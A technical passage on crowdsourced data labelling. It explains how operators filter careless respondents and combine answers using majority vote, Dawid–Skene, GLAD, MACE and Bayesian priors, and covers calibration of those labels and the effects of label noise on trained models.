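Compared with the error if everyone's bias were known perfectly, the error is twice as large with one control item per person and only 10 per cent larger with ten. But each control item replaces a useful answer and so lowers r. The best number of control items is close to the square root of the number of items each person answers, or about ten for someone who answers a hundred. Fewer are enough if the operator also learns about people from their answers to the new items. The same trade-off applies to yes-or-no labels, but the exact rule does not.

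Attention checks can be harder than their designers expect. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24 per cent of crowd workers passed a check meant to be simple and visible, despite a bonus for passing. Passing a check may also show only that somebody is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of comments about immigration, one annotator passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of just 0.13 with the others on whether a comment was negative. The researchers excluded that annotator and another who had passed two of three checks. The pass mark was 80 per cent, so annotators had to pass all three. Somebody with a 90 per cent chance of passing each check would fail to meet that mark 27 per cent of the time.

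Measuring how many careless people a check catches is difficult because researchers seldom know who was careless. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) solved this by assigning people to be careless. They showed 357 conscripts a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and asked them to rate his personality on 60 items. The conscripts were randomly assigned to answer carefully, to rush through the whole questionnaire without getting caught, or to rush through only the last third. The researchers hid three control statements among the items, including "I have never brushed my teeth". With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of careful respondents would fail, these statements caught 47 per cent of the fully careless group and 35 per cent of the partly careless one. Web users may behave differently from people told to be careless.

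### Time, repetition and dissent

Operators can also look for carelessness without adding questions. Very fast answers are the most obvious sign. Goldammer and colleagues scored each signal by how often it ranked a random careless respondent as more suspicious than a random careful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For people who were careless throughout, response time scored 0.87 and the control statements scored 0.76. For those who were careless only at the end, response time scored 0.68, because their normal pace in the first part hid the later rush.

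It is hard to choose a threshold for response times that are too short. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* used two questions with opposite meanings, since people who feel anxious should rarely say that they feel relaxed. When students spent a second or less per question, their answers to the two were unrelated, which suggests that they had not read them. Only 0.13 per cent of the questionnaires were that fast. A higher threshold would catch more people but could penalise those who had become faster with practice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, yet the tweets they agreed on had taken about as long as those they disagreed on. *Bias in the Loop* found the same average time, 55 seconds, for right and wrong answers, although people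 who spent more time overall were more accurate. Response time may therefore be more useful for assessing a person over many items than for assessing a single label.

Giving the same answer repeatedly is another warning sign of carelessness. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) lists workers excluded for overwhelmingly favouring one option, including one who chose the same option for 5,540 of 7,644 answers. But identical answers can be correct. If 5 per cent of photographs contain a bus, a perfect respondent says "no" 95 per cent of the time and would be removed by a rule that excludes anyone who gives the same answer to more than 80 per cent of items. In a short session the signal almost disappears, because an honest visitor who sees five of these photographs will answer "no" to all of them 77 per cent of the time. Goldammer and colleagues found that long runs of identical answers scored only 0.64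 at detecting fully careless respondents and did no better than chance at detecting partly careless ones.

A third filter removes people who often disagree with the majority. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes workers who labelled Reddit posts without reading them, even though the researchers had admitted only people with approval ratings of at least 98 per cent. The researchers then removed everyone who matched the majority of the other annotators on fewer than a quarter of posts. Most posts were neither for nor against Brexit, so somebody who answered "neither" every time would have passed easily. The filter can also remove experts who disagree with the majority because they notice what others miss.

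*SLVMEval* (2026), which asked people to compare videos, counted disagreement against a worker only on easy cases, where the other workers agreed almost unanimously. The researchers combined this with completion times and task accuracy, then reviewed the flagged workers by hand and excluded 227. Combining signals also helped in the conscript experiment. At the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, all 14 indirect signals together caught 73 per cent of the fully careless group, compared with 47 per cent for the control statements.

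Another option is to ask the same person the same question twice. A respondent with unusual but settled opinions will repeat the earlier answer, whereas somebody clicking at random often will not. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) excluded 16 of 145 annotators using large gaps between repeated ratings of the same picture, along with very fast and nearly constant answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that few annotation teams measure this kind of consistency, and most rely on agreement between people. On a website, the operator would have to recognise returning visitors and make sure they were not just remembering their first answer.

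### Filtering ratings of virtual clothes

A large Japanese project shows how much data these filters can remove. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to judge computer-generated pictures of people wearing particular clothes. They emailed users of an online fashion shop and entered participants in a lottery for a voucher worth about $20. The respondents were recruited volunteers rather than visitors who met a prompt by chance, but few were likely to be trained judges of such pictures.

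Each questionnaire contained 50 pictures to rate as natural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or unnatural. Five were control items with unambiguous answers. The researchers removed people who failed these, gave the same answer to more than 80 per cent of the items, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60 per cent. This cut the collection from 1,149,144 ratings to 480,412. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each questionnaire and discarded those at 0.4 or below, which left 431,800 ratings from 13,838 people. Average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

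Some of that rise was bound to happen. Removing people who disagree with the majority increases agreement, and discarding the questionnaires with the lowest alpha raises the average alpha, whether or not the remaining ratings are more accurate. Suppose ten people rate pictures in which the software has given a jacket the wrong number of buttons. Seven overlook the buttons and answer "natural", while three notice and answer "unnatural". If this happens often enough, a majority filter removes the three who were right, and the remaining seven agree perfectly.

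The control items are better evidence, because their correct answers did not depend on the majority. People who failed them were probably less attentive on the other pictures too. But Hirakawa and colleagues do not report how many ratings each rule removed, so it is unclear how much the control items contributed. They also randomly split the remaining raters of the test pictures into two groups, whose average scores had a rank correlation of 0.76. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but both groups had passed the same filters and could make the same mistakes.

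Researchers have long noted that annotators can agree and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where annotators agree closely on which pupils are engaged but consistently overlook the quiet ones. Low agreement is still a useful warning and may reveal unclear instructions, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out. An operator could check whether filtering has improved accuracy by keeping some control items out of the filtering rules and comparing the answers to them before and after filtering. For a judgement such as whether clothes look natural, those items would need answers that experts could defend.

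### When dissent is part of the answer

Filtering becomes riskier when people may reasonably give different answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested what common filters do to such data. They needed datasets that still included answers from known spammers, meaning people the original researchers had excluded after quality checks. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. The other, a 16-question survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences, had 40 spammers.

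Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways of ranking respondents by reliability. MACE, a statistical model, estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer instead of following a personal spamming habit. CrowdTruth scores people by how similar their answers are to others', giving less weight to ambiguous items. The third method averages each person's Cohen's kappa with everyone else. The researchers removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked people and compared the results with removing people at random.

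On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone, which correctly classified the 167 genuine respondents. On the harmful-language ratings, MACE and kappa beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of people. They were most accurate when they removed 2 to 4 per cent, or at most about five people, although there were 19 spammers.

Removing more people also generally reduced the variety of answers to each item, most sharply with CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues then compared each item's average rating after filtering with the average among the genuine respondents. Every method eventually widened the gap between the two. On the survey, the gap changed little while methods removed fewer than 5 per cent of people and grew after that.

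The reason lies in how the spammers behaved. Most of their answers looked like anyone else's, and the few spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When the researchers added artificial respondents who answered at random, however, all three filters detected them better than the baseline did. When the artificial respondents always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets, while MACE identified them perfectly in the harmful-language ratings but failed on the survey. On questions of opinion, someone who always picks the most popular answer often agrees with others, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a sincere dissenter.

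Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5 per cent of respondents based on their answers alone. To find more spammers, they recommend also using other evidence, such as time spent, past acceptance rates and test questions with verifiable answers. They ask researchers to preserve the answers they exclude, because so few datasets can be used to check a filter. Their evidence is limited to two datasets, and the original researchers may have wrongly excluded some people as spammers.

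The 5 per cent limit alone does not show that the try-on study was wrong to remove 58 per cent of its ratings in the first stage, because that study used control items as well as patterns of answers, and its respondents may have been less careful. But its majority rule has the risk that Fleisig and colleagues describe. Shoppers can sincerely differ over whether a sleeve looks natural, so a model trained on the remaining ratings learns the taste of those who tended to agree with the majority.

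## Combining several answers into one label

Even after the operator has removed careless respondents, the remaining answers often disagree. If four visitors say that a photograph contains a bus and one says that it does not, the operator needs a rule for turning the five answers into one label. The simplest rule is majority vote, which counts everyone equally. Other methods estimate how reliable each respondent is and give more weight to answers from the more reliable ones. These methods can be much more accurate, but they estimate reliability from each person's other answers, and most people who see a labelling prompt give very few.

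### Majority vote

Suppose each respondent answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. Three answers produce the right label if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three people who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach 89.6 per cent together. With five answers, the majority is right if five, four or three people are, and the probability is 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942. For any odd number of answers n, the formula is:

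P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n respondents are right.

| Accuracy of each respondent | 3 answers | 5 answers | 7 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The method works only if respondents do better than chance. At 60 per cent accuracy, extra answers improve the label slowly. At 50 per cent they do not improve it, and below that each extra pair makes it worse.

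Majority voting also needs people's errors to fall on different items. If a fifth of the photographs show trams, which 80 per cent of people mistake for buses, and 95 per cent of people label the rest correctly, average accuracy is still 80 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95). But the majority of three answers is right on only 81.5 per cent of the photographs, and the majority of five on 81.1 per cent. With more answers, the figure falls back towards 80 per cent, because nearly every tram gets the wrong label.

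### Giving better respondents more weight

Majority vote also wastes information when some people are much better than others. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) note that an operator who knew everybody's reliability could simply add up weighted votes. For a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weight for a respondent with accuracy p is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

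weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A respondent who is right 95 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The better respondent therefore outvotes seven of the weaker ones. A respondent who guesses gets zero. One who is right only 10 per cent of the time gets −2.20, so the operator reverses the answer and gives it the same weight as an answer from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time.

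An operator rarely knows these accuracies. Control items can reveal them, but each one takes up a question that could have been used to label a new item. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the accuracies from the answers alone.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene wanted to classify patients from the judgements of several clinicians. Their model assumes that every item has one unobserved true label and that every respondent has a fixed confusion matrix. It also assumes that respondents' answers are independent of each other given the true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, compares this to one signal reaching a receiver over several noisy channels.

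If the operator knew the true labels, filling in the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the operator knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the labels:

P(item has label k | answers) ∝ P(k) × the product, over respondents, of P(their answer | k)

The operator knows neither the true labels nor the matrices, so the method starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote. It then estimates the matrices from the labels, re-estimates the labels from the matrices, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation.

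Here is a small example with six photographs and three respondents, A, B and C.

| Photograph | A | B | C | Majority | P(bus), round 1 | P(bus), round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bus | Bus | No | Bus | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bus | Bus | No | Bus | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Bus | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | Bus | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Bus | No | No | No | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 6 | Bus | No | Bus | Bus | 0.33 | 0.11 |

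According to the majority, photographs 1, 2 and 6 contain a bus and the others do not. Counting each person's answers against those labels gives the first estimate of the matrices.

| Respondent | Says "bus" when there is one | Says "bus" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In photograph 5, A said "bus" and the other two said "no". The probability of those three answers is 1 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 if there is a bus and 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9 if there is none. The current estimate is that half the photographs contain a bus, so the two labels are equally likely before the answers are considered. Given the answers, the probability of a bus is 2/3, which reverses the majority's "no". The same calculation for photograph 6 gives 1/3, which also reverses the majority.

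In the second round, photograph 5 counts as two-thirds of a photograph with a bus and one-third of a photograph without one. The entries for A and B do not change, but C is now estimated to say "bus" for only 1/9 of the photographs with a bus and 8/9 of those without one. Putting these figures back into Bayes' rule raises the probability of a bus in photograph 5 to 0.89 and lowers it in photograph 6 to 0.11. A third round gives 0.96 and 0.04.

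A and B disagree about photographs 5 and 6, and their answers cancel exactly, so the label depends on C's answer. Because C contradicted A and B whenever they agreed, the method treats C's "no" as evidence for a bus. Majority vote used C's answers unchanged and, if the model is right, mislabelled both photographs.

Six photographs are far too few in practice. A score of 3 out of 3 makes the method treat a mistake by A as impossible, when A may just not have made one yet. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) uses a version that gives each worker a prior reliability, which keeps a few answers from producing such extreme estimates.

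The answers would fit equally well if C were always right, A and B were usually wrong, and every label were reversed. Karger and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that respondents are right more often than not on average, and starting from the majority vote has a similar effect. They also mention that the assumption can be justified by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. An operator training a model to recognise buses should not accept that definition, because it would make a tram a bus whenever most people called it one.

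Like majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model handles shared mistakes badly. When most people misjudge the trams, it gives the trams the wrong label and lowers its accuracy estimates for the few respondents who got them right. People who agree to lie together, or who all copy the same program, also violate the model's assumption that respondents make errors independently.

### Difficult items and spamming habits

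Dawid and Skene's respondents are equally reliable on every item of a class, whether the bus fills the frame or sits half-hidden behind a van. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, write its central formula as:

P(right answer) = σ(θ · e^γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

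Here θ is the respondent's ability, and e^γ is larger for easier items. A respondent with ability 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when e^γ is 1 and 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.25. A wrong answer to a hard item therefore counts less against a respondent than a wrong answer to an easy one.

In GLAD, however, a hard item can push a person of positive ability towards guessing but can never make that person more likely to be wrong than right, so the formula cannot describe a photograph that misleads competent people. Wullschleger and colleagues prefer the models that psychologists use to analyse exams. The simplest of these replaces the product with a difference, σ(θ − β), where θ is the person's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A person of ability 2 is right only 27 per cent of the time on an item of difficulty 3. The model can describe a misleading photograph but may still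 fail to recognise one, because if nearly everybody gives the same wrong answer, the answers look just like those to an easy item.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether these exam models still work when the correct labels are unknown. They used six crowdsourced datasets that experts had also labelled. On most of them, the models' estimates of ability and difficulty correlated highly with estimates made using the experts' labels. The models' consensus labels were steadier across datasets than those of most rival methods, but no single method was best on every dataset.

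MACE, the 2013 model that Fleisig and colleagues used as a filter, treats errors as the result of spamming habits, not difficult items. For example, a visitor might look at 30 per cent of the photographs and label those correctly, then press "no" for 95 per cent of the rest and "bus" for the other 5 per cent. This visitor says "bus" for 33.5 per cent of buses (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) and for 3.5 per cent of other photographs. A "no" from this visitor is weak evidence, but a "bus" is strong evidence because it is almost ten times as likely when there is a bus. A plain reliability score would give both answers the same weight.

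Under this assumption, respondents are at worst uninformative. MACE would therefore treat someone like C, who reliably gives the wrong answer, as a spammer and ignore the answers that decided the labels for photographs 5 and 6.

### How many answers to buy

Karger and colleagues asked how many answers per item an operator has to pay for. They describe a crowd by a single number, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over its members, where p is a member's probability of answering correctly. It is 1 if everybody is always right and 0 if everybody guesses. In their simplest crowd, each person is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who guesses, and q is the share of hammers.

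Suppose the operator could see who the hammers were. The label could then be wrong only if all ℓ answers to an item came from spammers, and even then a coin toss would be right half the time:

error = ½ · (1 − q)^ℓ

With 30 per cent hammers, an operator who can identify them needs 11 answers per item to bring the error down to 1 per cent, while majority vote needs nearly 60. With 15 per cent, the operator needs 25 answers and majority vote needs about 240. Halving the share of hammers thus roughly doubles the number of answers the operator needs and quadruples the number needed for majority vote.

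Operators can't see who the hammers are, but Karger and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs at most a constant multiple of the ideal number of answers. Like Dawid–Skene, it alternates between weighing the people and weighing the labels. The constant in their proof is large. If 30 per cent of people are hammers and the target error is 1 per cent, the proof guarantees success only with more than 560 answers per item. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the number of answers needed grows as a crowd gets worse, but much less useful for deciding how many to order.

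Their experiments were more encouraging. They paid 28 workers on Mechanical Turk to make 50 colour comparisons each, then drew smaller samples from the answers. They estimated q at about 0.175, which suggested that the algorithm would overtake majority vote at around five answers per item. It did so at around eight, when each worker was contributing about 14 answers.

Asking for extra answers only where the first few disagree, as reCAPTCHA did, can save money. Karger and colleagues proved that, for the worst kind of crowd, such a policy cuts the cost by at most a constant factor if people answer one batch and never return. That saving can still be worthwhile, but larger savings depend on recognising good respondents and sending them more items.

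### Three rules on a simulated crowd

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared majority vote and Dawid–Skene with a rule already used in production. The annotators were simulated. Five experts were right 85 to 97 per cent of the time, five mediocre annotators 58 to 72 per cent, and two adversarial ones 35 to 50 per cent. They gave three, five or seven answers to each of 1,500 yes-or-no items, and Beskorovainyi averaged the results over 60 runs.

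The production rule starts every annotator at a weight of 1. The weight rises by 0.1 whenever the annotator agrees with the weighted consensus and falls by 0.1 otherwise, staying between 0 and 2.

| Answers per item | Majority vote | Reliability-weighted vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

Dawid–Skene did slightly better with three answers per item than majority vote with five, and better with five than majority vote with seven. The weighted rule hardly helped, because the weight of anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time eventually rises to the limit. In the median case, experts and mediocre annotators both finished with a weight of 2. With three answers per item, even the adversarial annotators finished at 1.9, because the consensus used to score them was wrong on a fifth of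 the items. Running the rule over the data up to 20 times made almost no difference.

The two adversarial annotators account for only part of Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote. When Beskorovainyi replaced them with mediocre ones, the lead fell from 6–7 points to 3.0–3.5. The remaining lead came from telling experts apart from mediocre annotators. When annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, the lead grew to 8.7–10.8 points, because Dawid–Skene estimates a separate error rate for each class.

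This was close to an ideal test for Dawid–Skene, because the simulated annotators erred independently and found every item equally hard, as the model assumes. Real photographs fit these assumptions less well. Majority vote can also be the better choice when the annotators are all fairly good. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 such annotators, because the more complex models fitted noise in the data. The two findings are compatible, because weighting annotators helps most when they differ a great deal in accuracy and adds estimation errors when they don't.

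### When each person answers once or twice

Twelve annotators did all the labelling in that simulation, so each gave between 375 and 875 answers, whereas a visitor who solves one picture challenge and leaves gives only one.

What the operator learns about a person from one item is useful only for weighing that person's answers to other items, so it doesn't help when each person labels a single item. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) showed that majority vote is the best possible rule in that case, for yes-or-no questions where both labels are equally common and each person is equally reliable on both.

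A second answer from the same visitor adds little evidence about whether that visitor is reliable. Suppose 30 per cent of visitors are "hammers", who always answer correctly, and the rest guess at random between two options. One correct answer raises the chance that a visitor is a hammer from 30 to 46 per cent, and ten raise it to 99.8 per cent. These figures assume that the operator knows the right answers, but for most items it has only an uncertain consensus to compare against.

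Karger and colleagues found that their algorithm beats majority vote only above a certain threshold. If each item gets ℓ answers and each person gives r, the condition is:

(ℓ − 1) · (r − 1) · q² > 1

With 30 per cent hammers, this works out as follows.

| Answers each person gives | Answers each item needs before the algorithm beats majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 |

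Operators rarely know q, so they can't be sure which side of the threshold they are on. Ok and colleagues proved that when the number of items is very large, another algorithm, belief propagation, does at least as well as the better of the two on either side. It requires the operator to know how reliability varies across the crowd, and it can't extract information from single answers either.

More possible answers make the shortage worse. With K categories, Dawid–Skene has to estimate K(K − 1) probabilities per judge (*AGORA*, 2026). That is two for a yes-or-no question, 20 for a five-star rating and 90 for a choice among ten kinds of object. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets.

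The datasets on which researchers test these methods have many more labels per person than a website's records. In *QuMAB*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) count about 200 labels per person in CIFAR-10H, a set of object labels from 2,571 people, and about 42 in LabelMe, another set of image labels. They consider this too sparse to combine labels reliably, because the groups of people who label most items hardly overlap. To address this, they use a neural network that models all the annotators together, so that each one's answers inform the estimates for the others. But they built it around datasets with ten and thirteen annotators, who each gave roughly a thousand labels or more, so their results don't show what would work for visitors who answer once.

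When each visitor gives only one answer, the operator cannot estimate an individual visitor's confusion matrix, ability or tendency to spam. One remedy is to estimate a single confusion matrix for all visitors. For a yes-or-no question, this requires at least three answers per item. If visitors are asked whether a photograph shows a bus, the three unknowns are how common buses are, how often visitors spot them, and how often they report one that isn't there. The shares of photographs with no, one, two or three "yes" answers provide three independent figures, which are just enough to estimate these unknowns.

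Using a shared matrix can produce a label that differs from the majority's answer. Suppose visitors notice only 60 per cent of buses but say "bus" for just 2 per cent of other photographs. One visitor says "bus" and two say "no". A "bus" answer is 30 times as likely when the photograph contains a bus as when it doesn't (0.60 / 0.02), and a "no" is 0.41 times as likely (0.40 / 0.98). Multiplying the ratios for the three answers gives 5, so if half the photographs contain buses, the chance that this one does is 83 per cent. This does not contradict the proof by Ok and colleagues, which assumes that people are equally reliable on both classes.

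Sorting people into types is an intermediate remedy. *Online Label Aggregation* (2018) describes CommunityBCC, a version of Dawid–Skene that groups workers into communities with similar confusion matrices, and reports that it works better on sparse datasets than the version without communities. The model still needs some answers from a person to assign them to a community. If someone gives only one answer, the operator would have to rely on other information, such as the visitor's country, which measurably affected pass rates on reCAPTCHA's English words.

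The operator can also use evidence that doesn't come from respondents. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) needed to know whether a concept, such as a lizard, appeared in an image. They had nine Mechanical Turk workers label each of 300 images and found that the workers were wrong 13 per cent of the time. To combine several answers, they started from a prior probability that the concept was present and updated it with Bayes' rule. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount.

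The prior matters a great deal for rare things. If a lizard appears in 1 per cent of images, a single "yes" raises the probability only to 6 per cent, two raise it to 31 per cent and three to 75 per cent. Under majority vote, a single "yes" would be enough to accept the label. A model can provide a better prior based on the image itself. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, an existing model that scores how well a text matches a picture. If SigLIP gives a 90 per cent chance of a lizard, and one worker says "yes" and two say "no", the combined probability is 57 per cent.

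Their Bayesian method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. The saving may differ for a training set, because they were estimating correlations between concepts and the activity of units inside a neural network. The formula also assumes that every worker has the same error rate on every image, and they measured that rate on concepts chosen to be clear.

An operator who trains another classifier on the resulting labels takes a further risk, because the new model learns from SigLIP's answers as well as people's. If SigLIP mistakes a toy lizard for a real one, its answer makes the same mistake more likely in the consensus label, especially when the item has few human answers. reCAPTCHA limited this influence by giving a program's reading less weight than a person's.

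### How far to trust the probabilities

These methods choose a consensus label for each item and attach a probability to it. An operator might accept labels above 95 per cent and collect more answers for the rest, which works only if about 95 per cent of the labels marked "95 per cent" are right. Statisticians call probabilities calibrated when they match the share of correct labels in this way. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of these probabilities on 39 human-labelled datasets that also had reference labels.

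They found that an operator who treats the share of votes as a probability will generally be underconfident in the majority answer. In the earlier example of five respondents, suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time and four of them say "bus". The vote share is 80 per cent. But each "bus" multiplies the odds of a bus by four and each "no" divides them by four, so the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 and the true probability is 98.5 per cent. For a vote of three to two, the share is 60 per cent and the true probability is 80 per cent.

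Dawid–Skene and GLAD tend to be overconfident. They multiply the evidence from each answer as if the errors were independent, so ten people who share a misunderstanding can give a wrong label a probability very close to 1. Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian rule is perfectly calibrated when its model of the crowd is correct, so the overconfidence must come from assumptions that real crowds violate or from errors in the estimated matrices.

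To measure miscalibration, the researchers grouped labels by their stated probability and compared each group's average probability with the share of its labels that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A standard correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, 99 per cent becomes 91 per cent. The operator chooses T using items with known labels. Singer and colleagues also tried averaging a method's probabilities with those of majority vote and Dawid–Skene before scaling, because the two tend to err in opposite directions.

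| Method | Uncorrected error | After temperature scaling | After averaging and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 points | 10.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| GLAD | 13.7 points | 6.1 points | 6.3 points |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 points | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |

CrowdFM is a neural network that its developers trained on synthetic crowds. Without correction, all four methods were off by 12 to 14 points on average. Temperature scaling more than halved the error of the three model-based methods but did little for majority vote, partly because it leaves the share of a unanimous vote at 100 per cent, whether two people or ten took part.

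The model-based methods did considerably better with plentiful data. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten answers per item, Dawid–Skene's uncorrected error was 5.4 points, compared with 12.3 for majority vote, and scaling reduced Dawid–Skene's error to 1.6. A website that collects two or three answers per item has far fewer than these datasets, so its operator has less reason to take a stated 99 per cent literally.

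Fitting the temperature requires items with known labels. Control items already have them, but operators usually choose control items because their answers are beyond dispute. If people are right about 99 per cent of clear photographs and 80 per cent of blurred ones, a temperature fitted to the clear photographs will leave the probabilities for the blurred ones too high. It is better to have experts label a random sample of ordinary items, including those the experts disagree about.

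## What wrong labels do to the model trained on them

Whatever rule an operator uses to combine answers, some labels will be wrong. The harm depends on how many are wrong, and even more on which images they belong to. A model can learn to recognise buses well when 20 per cent of its labels are wrong at random, but a much smaller number of wrong labels will teach it to label trams as buses if they are all on images of trams.

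### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what makes a wrong label more likely. With uniform noise, every item is equally likely to get a wrong label. This would happen if the "yes" and "no" buttons were so close together that visitors hit the wrong one 5 per cent of the time, whatever the photograph showed.

With class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. Visitors who only glance at a photograph may miss a bus but rarely see one that isn't there, so photographs with buses are more likely to be labelled wrongly than photographs without them.

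With item-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item, even within a class. Nearly everyone recognises a bus that fills the frame, but many people miss one half-hidden behind a van. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) consider it reasonable to expect people to mislabel harder items more often.

### How wrong labels move the decision threshold

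Suppose that a share η of all photographs that look like a particular one really contain a bus. For a clear photograph η is close to 0 or 1, and for a blurred one it may be 0.6. Visitors miss a bus with probability m and report one that isn't there with probability f. The share of these photographs that end up with the label "yes" is then:

P(label "yes") = (1 − m) · η + f · (1 − η)

A flexible model trained on enough of these labels learns this share instead of η. It answers "yes" when the share is above one half, which happens when:

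η · (1 − m − f) > ½ − f

η > (½ − f) / (1 − m − f)

The last step requires m + f to be less than 1. Otherwise a visitor's "yes" would be no evidence of a bus, or even evidence against one.

| Buses missed (m) | False alarms (f) | The model answers "yes" when η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0% | Never |

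When both rates equal r, the threshold is (½ − r) / (1 − 2r), which is ½ for any r below one half, so equal error rates leave the best classifier unchanged. If visitors miss 30 per cent of buses and raise no false alarms, the threshold rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. A photograph with a 60 per cent chance of containing a bus then gets the label "yes" from visitors only 42 per cent of the time, so the model classifies it as "no". An unmistakable bus still gets "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so the model still classifies it correctly. Only doubtful photographs are affected unless visitors miss more than half of the buses, in which case the model never classifies a photograph as "yes".

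Menon and colleagues extended the result for equal error rates to item-dependent noise. The best classifier stays the same even if the error rate varies between photographs, as long as each photograph's rate is below one half and does not depend on its true class.

This reassurance applies to a flexible model with unlimited data. With limited data, noise slows learning. Menon and colleagues proved that a model's excess error on the true labels is at most 1 / (1 − 2r) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where r is the highest label error rate on any item. That factor is 1.25 when r is 10 per cent and 5 when it is 40 per cent. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a proof that even mild uniform noise can reduce a simple linear model to something like random guessing.

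The result also applies only to a threshold of one half. Suppose a site wants to act only when its model gives a probability of at least 90 per cent, and visitors answer wrongly 20 per cent of the time, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". Even an image that definitely shows a bus gets the label "yes" only 80 per cent of the time, so a model that reproduces the labels' frequencies never reaches 90 per cent.

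Uniform noise does even less damage when there are more than two classes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that with ten classes, the best classifier for the clean labels is also the best for the noisy ones until 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. If 80 per cent are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the right class still gets 20 per cent of the labels and each wrong class gets only about 9. When the errors depend on the class, the limit can be as low as 50 per cent, because most of the errors may fall in one wrong class. Errors concentrated on borderline items can reduce accuracy even when they are rare overall, because the error rate on those few items can still be very high.

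### Errors that most people share

The trams that 80 per cent of people mistake for buses are an example of such a hidden rate. The best prediction of a tram's label is "bus", and majority voting only makes the mistake more consistent and easier to learn.

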